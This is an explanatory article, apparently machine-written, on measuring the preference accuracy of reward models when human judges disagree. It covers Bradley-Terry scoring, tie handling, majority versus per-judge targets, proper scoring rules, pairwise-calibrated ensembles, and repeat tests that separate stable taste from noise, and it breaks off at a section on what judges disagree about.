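# Preference accuracy across judges who differ, as a test of learned value representations

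## What are preference accuracy and a learned value representation?

Preference accuracy measures how well a trained model predicts what people prefer. A researcher shows a person two options, records which one the person picks, and checks whether the model ranks the same option higher. The model's preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the person. Developers of language models use it to test reward models, which score replies so that a language model can be trained towards the ones people like. Psychologists use similar measures to test models of how people judge faces or paintings. Researchers in both fields treat the result as evidence about a learned value representation, meaning whatever in the trained model lets it rank options as people would.

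### Preference pairs, judges and reward models

A preference pair is two options, usually two replies to one request, together with a record of which one a judge picked. The judge is the person who compares them, also called an annotator, rater or labeler. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on replies from many language models. The request asks who the South African president is. The reply from the model Flan-T5-XXL is just the name Jacob Zuma. The reply from GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The judge picked GPT-4's reply. The record doesn't include the reason, which may have been the name, the caution or the fuller sentence.

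Researchers collect comparisons because people find them easy. Choosing between two replies takes less effort than writing an ideal one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparing items is also easier than scoring them consistently.

A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each reply a score. It is usually built by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the model converts the request and reply into a list of numbers called features (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) built reward models this way from about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It then trained a language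 model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Judges supply choices and a reward model supplies scores, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of reply A and r(B) for the score of reply B. Then

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

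The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives A a probability of 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs, where "chosen" is the reply the judge picked and "rejected" is the other one.

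The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends instead testing a reward model by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, along with its calibration and its effects in use.

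The formula also has no term for the judge, so the predicted probability is the same whoever is judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's assumptions ("no annotator effects"), along with the assumptions that preferences are transitive and that a single number determines them. A prediction of 0.7 therefore fits both a population in which 70% of judges always pick A and the rest always pick B, and one in which every judge picks A 70% of the time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the assumption as an average over judges and describe the practice as "postulating a single user" whose preferences are the average of everyone's.

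Sometimes no such single user can exist. Suppose three judges rank three replies, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the last as C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and no single set of scores can match all three majorities. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds, among the sets of probabilities a single score can produce, the one closest to how the judges actually divide. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions), averaged over the pairs in proportion to how often the data compare them. If the data compare the three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the judges divide two to one on each.

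### Counting agreement on five pairs

Testing a reward model is a matter of counting. On N preference pairs that played no part in training,

preference accuracy = (number of pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / N.

Names vary. *RewardUQ* (2026), for instance, calls the same quantity the win rate. Suppose a judge called Ana compares replies to five requests, and a reward model scores the same replies:

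| Pair | How the replies differ | r(A) | r(B) | P(A over B) | Model's pick | Ana's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B contains an error | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.85 | A | A |
| 2 | B is shorter | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.31 | B | B |
| 3 | A contains an error | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.55 | A | B |
| 4 | A contains an error | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 | B | B |
| 5 | A is shorter | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.77 | A | A |

The model matches Ana on every pair except pair 3, so its preference accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. Tossing a coin would give 50% on average, which is the chance level for pairs. The chance level is lower when there are more options. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used type of test for reward models, one of four replies is right, so chance is 25%. Five pairs are far too few for a real test, since a coin gets at least four of them right almost one time in five.

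Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. The model got pair 3 wrong by 0.2 points. If it had been wrong by 10 points, its accuracy would still be 80%, but the training loss on that pair would have been about 10 instead of 0.8. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show formally in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks the options, so two models with the same accuracy can separate good replies from bad ones by very different margins.

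Accuracy also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose the model had given both replies in pair 3 a score of 1.4. Counting the tie as an error leaves the accuracy at 80%, counting it as half right gives 90%, and dropping the pair gives 100%. On real tests, this choice can affect the score more than the quality of the model does. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested video reward models on pairs of clips. They had deliberately spoiled one clip in each pair, so the right answer was known in advance. One model, LiFT, gave both clips the same score on 61% of the pairs. It was right on about half of the rest, so half credit for ties would put it at 50%, the level of chance. Counting ties as errors gave it 19.5%, which wrongly suggests that it usually preferred the spoiled clip.

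Ties can also come from a fault in the test. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its experiment cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. After the cut, 649 of 8,000 pairs had identical inputs (a few had been identical from the start), and the scoring rule marked all of them wrong. Giving these ties half credit, with no other change, raised the accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. Half credit is probably the safest default, because a model that cannot tell any pair apart then scores 50%, the same as random guessing, and a model gains nothing by abstaining on hard pairs.

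Judges can also call a tie, in which case a tie may be the right answer. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of automatic scoring metrics, treats the scorer as a classifier with three possible outputs (A, B or tie) and credits it for the ties it predicts correctly. The 50% baseline no longer applies under that rule. Malik and colleagues have a separate set of questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, they check that every right answer outscores every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

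### Three things called a learned value representation

The reward model in the table is a function r that takes a request and a reply and returns the same number for everybody. This is what "learned value representation" most often means. A model that makes the same prediction for every judge is called a pooled model, so a standard reward model is pooled.

A representation can instead consist of shared features that each judge weights differently. Barreto and colleagues write the score of a reply y to a request x for judge h as

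r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features shared by all judges, w_h is one judge's list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Training learns the features from many judges at once. For a new judge, the features stay fixed, and a few dozen of that person's choices are enough to estimate the weights. The idea is older than language models and works for other material. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, places faces, artworks, photographs and jokes on shared axes and estimates how much each person weights each axis. For artworks, one axis runs from abstract to figurative, and some people weight it in the opposite direction to the majority.

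The term can also refer to the internal states of a language model that nobody has trained to score anything. As the model processes a reply, each layer produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on those states while leaving the language model unchanged. Kirin fed pairs of conversations to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs its stack of layers four times for every word fragment, and trained a linear probe to predict from the states which reply a person had preferred. The probe was right on 61.5% of new pairs. Much like a reward model, it gives each reply a weighted sum of features and compares the sums. It is also pooled, because its input doesn't identify the judge. Unlike a reward model's accuracy, which reflects what a network can learn from training on preferences, a probe's accuracy reflects what a simple classifier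 can extract from the network's existing states.

### A second judge

Ben now judges the same five pairs. He also avoids replies with errors, so he agrees with Ana on pairs 1, 3 and 4. But he likes long replies, unlike Ana, and reverses her answers on pairs 2 and 5. There are now ten judgments to predict.

A pooled model has to make the same pick for both judges. On pair 2, Ben prefers A and Ana prefers B, so the model can match only one of them, and even a tie with half credit earns only one point out of two. The same holds for pair 5. Any pooled model therefore loses at least two of the ten points and can't score above 80%. The model in the table gets four out of five against Ana and two out of five against Ben, or 60% overall. Correcting its mistake on pair 3 would bring it to 80%, with all five of Ana's answers right and three of Ben's. A model that had learned Ben's taste for length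 would also reach 80%, with all five of Ben's answers right and three of Ana's, so the overall figure can't be used to tell whose taste a model has learned.

The argument extends to any number of judges. If a share p of them would pick A, a pooled model is most accurate when it picks the reply that the larger group prefers, and its accuracy is then the larger of p and 1 − p. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a 51–49 split, where the best single pick still leaves 49% of people with the reply they did not want.

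Ana and Ben split evenly on pairs 2 and 5, so the best fit under Bradley-Terry training gives the two replies in each of those pairs equal scores. The fitted scores therefore reflect no preference about length, although Ana and Ben each have one.

A model can resolve the conflict by using the same features for both judges but weighting them separately for each. If the features are correctness and brevity, Ana's weights could be 2 and 1, and Ben's 2 and −1. In pair 2, reply B is shorter, so it scores higher than reply A for Ana and lower for Ben. These weights reproduce all ten judgments, but the model has to know who is judging and needs some of that person's earlier judgments to set the weights.

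The example doesn't settle whose judgments a model should be scored against. The model is 80% accurate for Ana and 40% for Ben, and on pairs 2 and 5 there is no majority to match. Neither figure means much without some idea of how high a score was possible. The larger of two reward models that Stiennon and colleagues tried on summaries of news articles agreed with judges 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the judges agreed with one another (66.9%). Weights that fit Ana and Ben perfectly are also no evidence about Carla, whose preferences nobody has asked about. Whether a model also predicts the preferences of people like her matters a great deal in practice, because most people who use a language model never judged a pair in its training data.

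## How is accuracy scored when judges disagree?

Ana and Ben's disagreement on pairs 2 and 5 left no majority, but a larger panel usually has one. Suppose 100 judges compare pairs of replies that differ only in length. Eighty, like Ana, always pick the shorter reply, and twenty, like Ben, always pick the longer one. A pooled model that always picks the shorter reply matches every answer from the eighty judges and none from the twenty, or 80% of all answers. It also matches the majority's choice on every pair. A researcher could truthfully report its accuracy as 100%, 80% or 0%, depending on what the model should predict and how the researcher averages the results.

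### Choosing a target

| Target | What the score measures | Pooled model in the example | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random judge's answer | How often the next person will agree with the model | 80% | Whether a miss comes from a bad pick or from divided judges |
| The majority's answer | How often the model sides with the larger group | 100% | The size of the minority |
| Only pairs on which judges agree | How often the model is right on clear cases | No pairs left to score | All differences of taste |
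| The preference share | How well the model predicts the division of votes | Off by 20 percentage points on every pair | Who holds which view |

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Binary* that preference data usually contain one person's choice per pair, which makes a random judge's answer the default target. This target suits a developer who wants to know how often users will agree with the model. But a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may have picked a reply with an error, or it may have picked well and been scored against a judge in the minority.

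A model's accuracy can be scored against the majority's choice or against each judge's choice. Scoring against the majority treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split, and the two methods can give very different figures on real data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives the average share of judges who chose the majority's option in several datasets. The share was 63% in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair, and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries. A model that always sided with the majority in MultiPref would score 100% against the majority and 63% against individual judges.

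When there are only a few judges, the majority label looks better at predicting individual judges than it is, because each judge's own vote helps decide it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests language models that imitate one judge after reading a few of that judge's earlier answers. Three people labelled each item. The majority label matched a person's own label 79.8% of the time on harmlessness and 76.7% on helpfulness, while the models' imitations matched it only 49.0% and 52.7% of the time. But if three people chose at random among three labels, each would still match the majority 71% of the time when a majority existed.

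A leave-one-out comparison avoids the problem. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people compare arguments and used their choices to check an automated judge (a language model that compares options in place of a person). The automated judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. The researchers then removed one person at a time and checked whether that person or the automated judge agreed more with everyone else. The automated judge did at least as well in 84.1% of cases. That figure compares the automated judge with a typical person, so it is not an accuracy and can be high because people predict each other badly.

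Some researchers keep only the pairs on which judges agree. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a test of reward models for text, images and other media, a small group of PhD students judged the pairs, and the researchers removed the 15% of samples on which the students could not reach a consensus. This filter makes sense if judges disagree because of mistakes, but if they disagree because their tastes differ, it removes the pairs that could test whether a model has learned those differences.

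Agreement figures also depend on how often judges would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four automated judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers were faithful to their sources. Because they gave most answers the same label, chance agreement was 74.7%, and Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two judges, was 0.379. For preference pairs in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so κ = 2 × accuracy − 1.

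The preference share keeps the most information about a pair. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the human answer as the truth, but notes that the target may have to be a distribution of answers where people systematically disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues tried such a target on 150 pairs. They asked three people to estimate how ten others would divide on each pair, then compared the average estimate with the prediction of a widely used reward model. The model's predictions differed from the estimated share by an average of 16 percentage points on requests with a single correct answer and 26 points on requests with several good answers. However, the researchers didn't collect actual votes to check the estimates against.

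For each pair, a model has to match the share of judges who prefer each option. Matching only the overall spread of opinion is easier and less useful. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings of code by experts and by language models, and concluded that a model can learn the overall spread of human opinion without learning what decides particular cases.

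Even perfect shares don't identify the judges' tastes. Ana and Ben would still split evenly on pairs 2 and 5 if one had picked the short reply in pair 2 and the long one in pair 5, and the other had done the reverse. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of judges can produce the same shares, so nobody can recover the true mixture from shares alone.

### Averaging over answers, judges and groups

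Suppose a model matches every answer from 80 of 100 judges and none from the other 20. If all the judges answer equally often, averaging over answers and averaging over judges both give 80%. If the 80 instead answer 10 pairs each and the 20 answer 40 each, both groups supply 800 answers. The average over answers then falls to 50%, because it gives more weight to judges who answer more. Averaging the judges' individual accuracies still gives 80%, since each judge counts once.

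Averaging the groups' accuracies gives each group the same weight whatever its size, and the result here is 50%. A researcher can also report the worst group's accuracy, which is 0%. *PAFO* (2026), a method for training fairer reward models, notes that the majority usually supplies most of the training data, so a model trained on everyone's answers tends to learn the majority's preferences. The overall average does little to reveal this, because the majority usually supplies most of the test data too.

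A pooled model can't do well for both groups in the example. If it picks the shorter reply in a fraction a of the pairs, its accuracy is a for the eighty judges and 1 − a for the twenty. Its overall accuracy is 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a), or 0.2 + 0.6a. The worst group's accuracy is highest when a is one half, which gives both groups 50%, so no pooled model can beat random picking on this measure. A judge-specific model could score 100% for both groups. Worst-group accuracy is therefore useful for showing that one model doesn't serve everybody, but it's a poor way to choose between pooled models when tastes are directly opposed.

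The worst-group score also depends on how the researcher draws the groups. Suppose the 100 judges come from two countries, each with 40 judges who like short replies and 10 who like long ones. If the researcher groups them by country, a model that always picks the shorter reply scores 80% in both groups. The worst-group score is therefore 80%, even though the model is wrong about the same 20 people on every pair.

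Pairs that all judges agree on can also hide the failure. If the test has nine such pairs for each pair about length, and the pooled model gets all of them right, its accuracy rises to 98% overall and to 90% for the twenty judges. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) addresses this by reporting two accuracies for each country, one on all its pairs and one on the pairs where the country's preferences differ from a global model's picks. The pooled model would score 0% for the twenty judges on that second set. For the same judges, a model that reversed every pick of the pooled model would score 100% on the second set but only 10% on all pairs, so the paper warns against reading the second figure alone.

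### Brier and log scores

Accuracy measures how often a model's pick matches the judges' picks, and ignores the probability the model gave. Suppose seven of ten judges prefer A to B. A model that gives A a probability of 51%, predicting an almost even split, scores 70% because it picks A and seven judges agree. A model that gives A a probability of 99%, predicting near unanimity, gets the same score.

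The Brier score and the log score use the probability itself. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A, and let y be 1 if a judge picks A and 0 if the judge picks B. The Brier score for that answer is (q − y)². The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the judge picked, which is also the loss used in Bradley-Terry training. Lower is better for both. The table gives the averages over the ten judges:

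| Model's probability for A | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.370 | 0.950 |
| 0.51 | 70% | 0.246 | 0.685 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.294 | 1.389 |

The Brier score and the log score are both best when the model predicts the true share, 0.70. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. The prediction of 0.99 scores worse than an uninformative prediction of 0.50, which would get a Brier score of 0.250 and a log score of 0.693.

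With a preference share of p, the average Brier score works out as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a 7–3 split, comes from disagreement between the judges, and no single prediction can reduce it. The other term is the squared distance between the prediction and the share. Some researchers, including Halpern and colleagues, use "Brier score" for this distance alone, so a prediction of 0.7 on the 7–3 pair scores 0 in their paper and 0.21 under the usual definition. The log score differs mainly in penalizing overconfidence more heavily. Raising the prediction on the same pair from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than 0.01 to the Brier score but increases the log score from 1.39 to 2.07.

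If a model only makes picks, a researcher can still account for the split by measuring regret, the extra share of judges who disagree with the model's pick compared with the majority's choice. Picking B on the 7–3 pair has a regret of 0.4, because 70% of the judges disagree instead of 30%. On a 51–49 pair, the wrong pick has a regret of only 0.02.

Training on majority labels encourages overconfidence. If a developer replaces the 7–3 vote with the single label "A", the training loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied a language model trained to classify hateful and offensive posts, and its results suggest that majority labels make the model overconfident on posts that people disagree about. The evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models, and the paper only hypothesizes that the same is true of reward models.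 *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on soft labels, which would make the target for this pair 0.7.

A calibrated model can still be wrong about every pair. Researchers usually call a model calibrated if, among the cases where it predicts 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that this constrains only an average. Suppose 90% of judges prefer the first option in half of a test's pairs, and 50% prefer it in the rest. A model that predicts 70% for the first option on every pair is calibrated, because 70% is the average, but each prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

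### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, require a match on each pair. They use an ensemble, meaning several reward functions with weights that add up to 1. Each function picks the reply it scores higher. The ensemble's predicted share for A is the total weight of the functions that pick A:

p̂ = α₁·1[r₁(A) > r₁(B)] + … + α_k·1[r_k(A) > r_k(B)].

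The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p)² over pairs is at most ε. In the example with 100 judges, an ensemble that gives weight 0.8 to a function favouring short replies and 0.2 to one favouring long replies has an error of zero. The short-reply function alone has an error of 0.2², or 0.04.

Copying every judge would also give an error of zero, but it would take as many reward functions as there are judges with different preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble is enough for a close match, provided that some reward function can reproduce each judge's preferences. If k judges are drawn at random and each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k, the ensemble's average squared error on a pair with preference share p is p(1 − p)/k, the usual sampling variance of a share. This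 is at most 1/(4k), the value at p = 0.5. Since random draws stay within this bound on average, at least one set of k judges must do so too. For a population of any size, 25 reward functions are therefore enough to keep the error to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

The proof doesn't provide a way to find the ensemble, because nobody observes the judges' complete reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with only one request and every share known. In practice, they build an ensemble by training a reward model on the observed shares, training the next one on the remaining errors, adjusting all the weights, and repeating.

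They tested this procedure on four datasets, training eight reward models on each from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Human judges supplied the votes in three datasets, and ten existing reward models did so in the fourth. They compared the ensembles with an ideal single model that picks the majority's reply on every pair. Its error on a pair is the square of the minority's share, or 0.09 when the judges split 7–3. On requests kept out of training, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower error than this ideal model on all four datasets. The improvement levelled off at around six models.

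The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because the ideal model can only predict 0% or 100%. A single model that predicted 70% on the 7–3 pair would have no error on that pair. The experiment shows that several picks represent a divided population better than one pick. It doesn't show that an ensemble predicts shares better than one model with good probabilities. An ensemble does have the advantage that developers can train a separate language model on each reward function, and so offer users replies that suit different tastes.

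A guarantee about extreme views can also leave minorities unrepresented. Halpern and colleagues call a reward function an outlier if it disagrees with a random judge much more often than the best single function does. They prove that a developer can remove outliers and keep the calibration error within a bound. In the example, the best single function disagrees with 20% of judges, and the long-reply function disagrees with 80%. If the developer sets the limit at three times the best function's rate, or 60%, the long-reply function is an outlier. Removing it leaves only the short-reply function, with its error of 0.04, and the twenty judges are again unrepresented.

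### Training automated judges to state preference shares

A language model used as an automated judge normally names the better of two replies. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to estimate the share of a population that would prefer reply B. They compared two ways of using 50,000 judgments. In the first, they collected ten judgments on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the model to predict the observed share. In the second, they collected one judgment on each of 50,000 pairs and used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (q − y)², one minus the Brier score, where q is the model's estimate and y is 1 if the judge preferred B and 0 otherwise.

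A single judgment is always 0 or 1, so it may seem odd that a model could learn shares from it. But the Brier score is proper, and a model that faces many similar pairs gets the highest average reward by stating the true share. The single judgments in fact worked better, probably because the model saw ten times as many different pairs:

| Gemma-2-9B | Mean squared error from the share | Agreement with the majority |
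|---|---|---|
| Asked for a probability, no extra training | 0.126 | 77.7% |
| Probability computed from the model's internal scores for "A" and "B" | 0.116 | 80.7% |
| Same internal scores, rescaled by one constant | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| Trained on shares from ten judgments | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Trained on single judgments, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% |

Rescaling the internal scores makes all the probabilities more or less extreme without changing any pick. It reduced the error by 28% but did not change agreement, so the improvement would not have shown up in accuracy alone. Rescaling also accounts for much of the training's improvement in error. Even the best version had a root-mean-square error of about 28 percentage points, which is large for a model meant to distinguish a 50–50 pair from an 80–20 one.

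Training also made the answers depend less on the order of the replies. When the researchers swapped the replies, Qwen-2.5-7B gave consistent verdicts on only 49.6% of pairs before training and 90.1% after training with the Brier reward. A preference share that changes with the order of the replies can't be a measure of how a population is divided.

The study's main weakness is that its judgments came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, answering as randomly chosen personas, rather than from people. Li and colleagues also tested their models on 1,000 pairs that three human experts had judged, and Gemma-2-9B with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, against 66.5% for GPT-4. But that test scored only the models' picks, so it doesn't show whether the shares they stated match how people divide.

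*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) includes a small check of its automated judge, gpt-6-luna, against people. Two of its authors read descriptions of students and predicted which of two answers each student would prefer, and the judge gave probabilities for the same choices. If two people each pick an option with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 52% for q = 0.6 and 82% for q = 0.9. The two authors agreed on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least confident and 82% of those where it was most confident, close to the 52% and 82% its probabilities implied. Two readers are a very small population, and they were predicting a student's preference instead of giving their own.

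## Is disagreement a matter of taste or of noise?

Suppose 100 judges each compare replies A and B once, and 50 pick each reply. The judges might be guessing because they find the replies so close, in which case half of them would switch if they answered again. They might instead belong to two camps with firm and opposite tastes, like Ana's and Ben's over length. Or they might all have no preference, and have picked a reply only because the form gave them no other choice.

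A developer should respond differently to each population. If the judges are guessing, the developer should collect more answers and average them. If they form two camps, different users need different replies. Judges without a preference need a form that lets them say so, or a more specific question. The cause also matters for testing a learned value representation, because a model with enough information about each judge could predict the answers of both camps, but no model can predict a guess. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't.

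### Three quantities behind a split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a workshop paper, describe each pair with three numbers. They record an answer as +1 for A, −1 for B, and 0 for no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and replies that a judge can't compare. For one judge and one pair, let m be the average of the answers that the judge would give over many occasions, and let a be the probability that the judge has no strict preference. A judge who always picks A has m = 1. One who picks A 75% of the time and B otherwise has m = 0.5. The three numbers are then:

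- μ (mu), the average of m over all judges, which measures the aggregate preference
- τ (tau), the variance of m over all judges, which measures persistent disagreement
- α (alpha), the average of a over all judges, which is the share of answers without a strict preference

The three populations have the same μ but differ in τ and α:

| Population | μ | τ | α | Two judges disagree | One judge changes answer on a repeat |
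|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

When the form forces a choice, Saravanan and colleagues assume that a judge without a preference picks as if by tossing a fair coin. The share of judges who pick A is then p = (1 + μ)/2, so μ = 2p − 1, and an 80–20 split gives μ = 0.6. If each judge answers once and the data don't record who answered, μ is all that anyone can learn from the answers, because τ and α don't appear in the formula. They can take any values within two limits:

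α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

A judge can't lean towards a reply more often than the judge has a preference at all, so |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging this over judges gives the limit on α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is no larger than |m|, so m² ≤ 1 − a as well. The average of m² is μ² + τ, which gives the limit on τ. Saravanan and colleagues construct a population for every combination of values that the limits allow, so the limits can't be narrowed.

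An 80–20 split could therefore come from judges who each pick A 80% of the time (τ = 0), or from a population in which 80% always pick A and 20% always pick B (τ = 0.64). It could also come from a population in which 60% always pick A and 40% have no preference and pick A half the time (α = 0.4, τ = 0.24). Asking more judges wouldn't help, because all three populations generate the same data. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any rule that uses these answers to tell two such populations apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

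The proof depends on the answers being anonymous. If the data show that one person repeatedly picked the shorter reply, that person probably prefers short replies, and judge-specific models use this kind of pattern.

### The repeat test

We can find τ by asking the same judge the same question twice. If answers are coded as +1 and −1, the product of two answers is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − average product)/2.

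For two judges chosen at random, the answers are independent and each averages μ, so the average product is μ². They disagree with probability

D(two judges) = (1 − μ²)/2.

For one judge who answers twice, each answer averages m. If the two answers are independent given the judge, the average product for that judge is m². Averaging m² over judges gives μ² + τ, so

D(same judge) = (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

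Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves

D(two judges) − D(same judge) = τ/2.

Suppose two judges disagree 42% of the time, and a judge who answers the same question again changes the answer 20% of the time. The gap is 22 percentage points, so τ = 0.44. The 42% also implies that μ² = 0.16, which corresponds to a 70–30 split. For that split, τ can range from 0 to 0.84, so the persistent disagreement here is about half the largest possible amount.

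The test measures how much persistent disagreement there is, but not how it is distributed among judges. A τ of 0.44 with a 70–30 split fits a population in which 76% of judges favour A, 24% favour B, and each picks their favourite 89% of the time. It also fits one in which 50% always pick A, 10% always pick B, and the remaining 40% have no preference on this pair and pick at random. Repeated judgments also can't distinguish guessing from having no preference, as the table above shows.

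The calculation fails if judges remember their first answer. Suppose half of the judges in the example repeated what they had said before. Without memory, 40% of answers would have changed instead of 20%, and τ would be 0.04, so the apparent tastes would come almost entirely from memory. If all the judges guessed and then remembered their guesses, they would look exactly like two camps with firm tastes. A longer delay reduces this problem but allows real changes of mind, which make τ look too small. Reversing the order of the replies also helps, since a judge who always picks the reply on the left would otherwise appear to have a stable taste.

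A precise estimate of τ also takes many repeats. With 64 judges answering one pair twice, the estimate in the example would have a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily fall anywhere between 0.24 and 0.64. The formal guarantee from Saravanan and colleagues requires far more answers. Suppose a researcher wants to be 95% sure of choosing the right response to one pair, and τ and α each lie 0.1 from the cut-offs for that choice. The guarantee then requires about 15,000 repeats, 61,000 single answers and 1,000 answers from a form with a tie option. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and a researcher can reduce the number of repeats needed by spreading them over many pairs, because the formula also holds for averages.

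The paper's experiments are synthetic. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 360 pairs, each of which called for averaging, personalising or asking a better question, with the same values of μ in each group. With only single answers, a rule could not tell the three groups apart. Repeats identified the pairs that needed personalising, a tie option identified those that needed a better question, and only the two together identified all three groups. The simulated judges were built without memory, so the experiments confirm the algebra but do not test whether people satisfy its main assumption.

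A large τ doesn't prove that judges hold different values. One judge may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". They will disagree in the same way every time, so their difference will count as taste in the repeat test, even though clearer instructions might remove it.

### Letting judges decline to choose

A tie option measures α directly if judges choose it whenever they have no preference, and only then. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for training reward models on how strongly people prefer one reply over another, reports that 26.3% of the answers in its version of MultiPref were ties. Under that assumption, α averaged about 0.26 over the pairs in that dataset.

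However, a judge's tie rate depends partly on how readily that judge calls a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of images, found tie rates from 0% to 25.7% across judges. Those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, which the study interprets as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Saravanan and colleagues show that offering the tie option on repeats as well would reveal how much of α comes from stable differences between judges. A form could also replace the single tie button with separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare".

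Researchers often discard this information when they prepare training data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for A and half for B, then drops any pair with an even result. Four judges who split two against two and four who all call a tie both produce a soft label of 0.5, so the pair is dropped in either case. Half votes give the same share, on average, as settling each tie with a fair coin, so the label depends only on μ.

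Without a tie option, even μ can be wrong. Suppose 60 judges with real preferences divide evenly between a long reply and a short one, and 40 with no preference all pick the long one because it looks like more work went into it. The long reply gets 70% of the votes, even though the judges with real preferences are evenly split. Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced choices no longer identify μ if judges with no preference may favour one option by an unknown amount.

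### What judges disagree about

Few preference datasets include repeats, so researchers have often inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* (2025). The first, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs. In the second, HelpSteer2, three to five judges scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the differences between scores.

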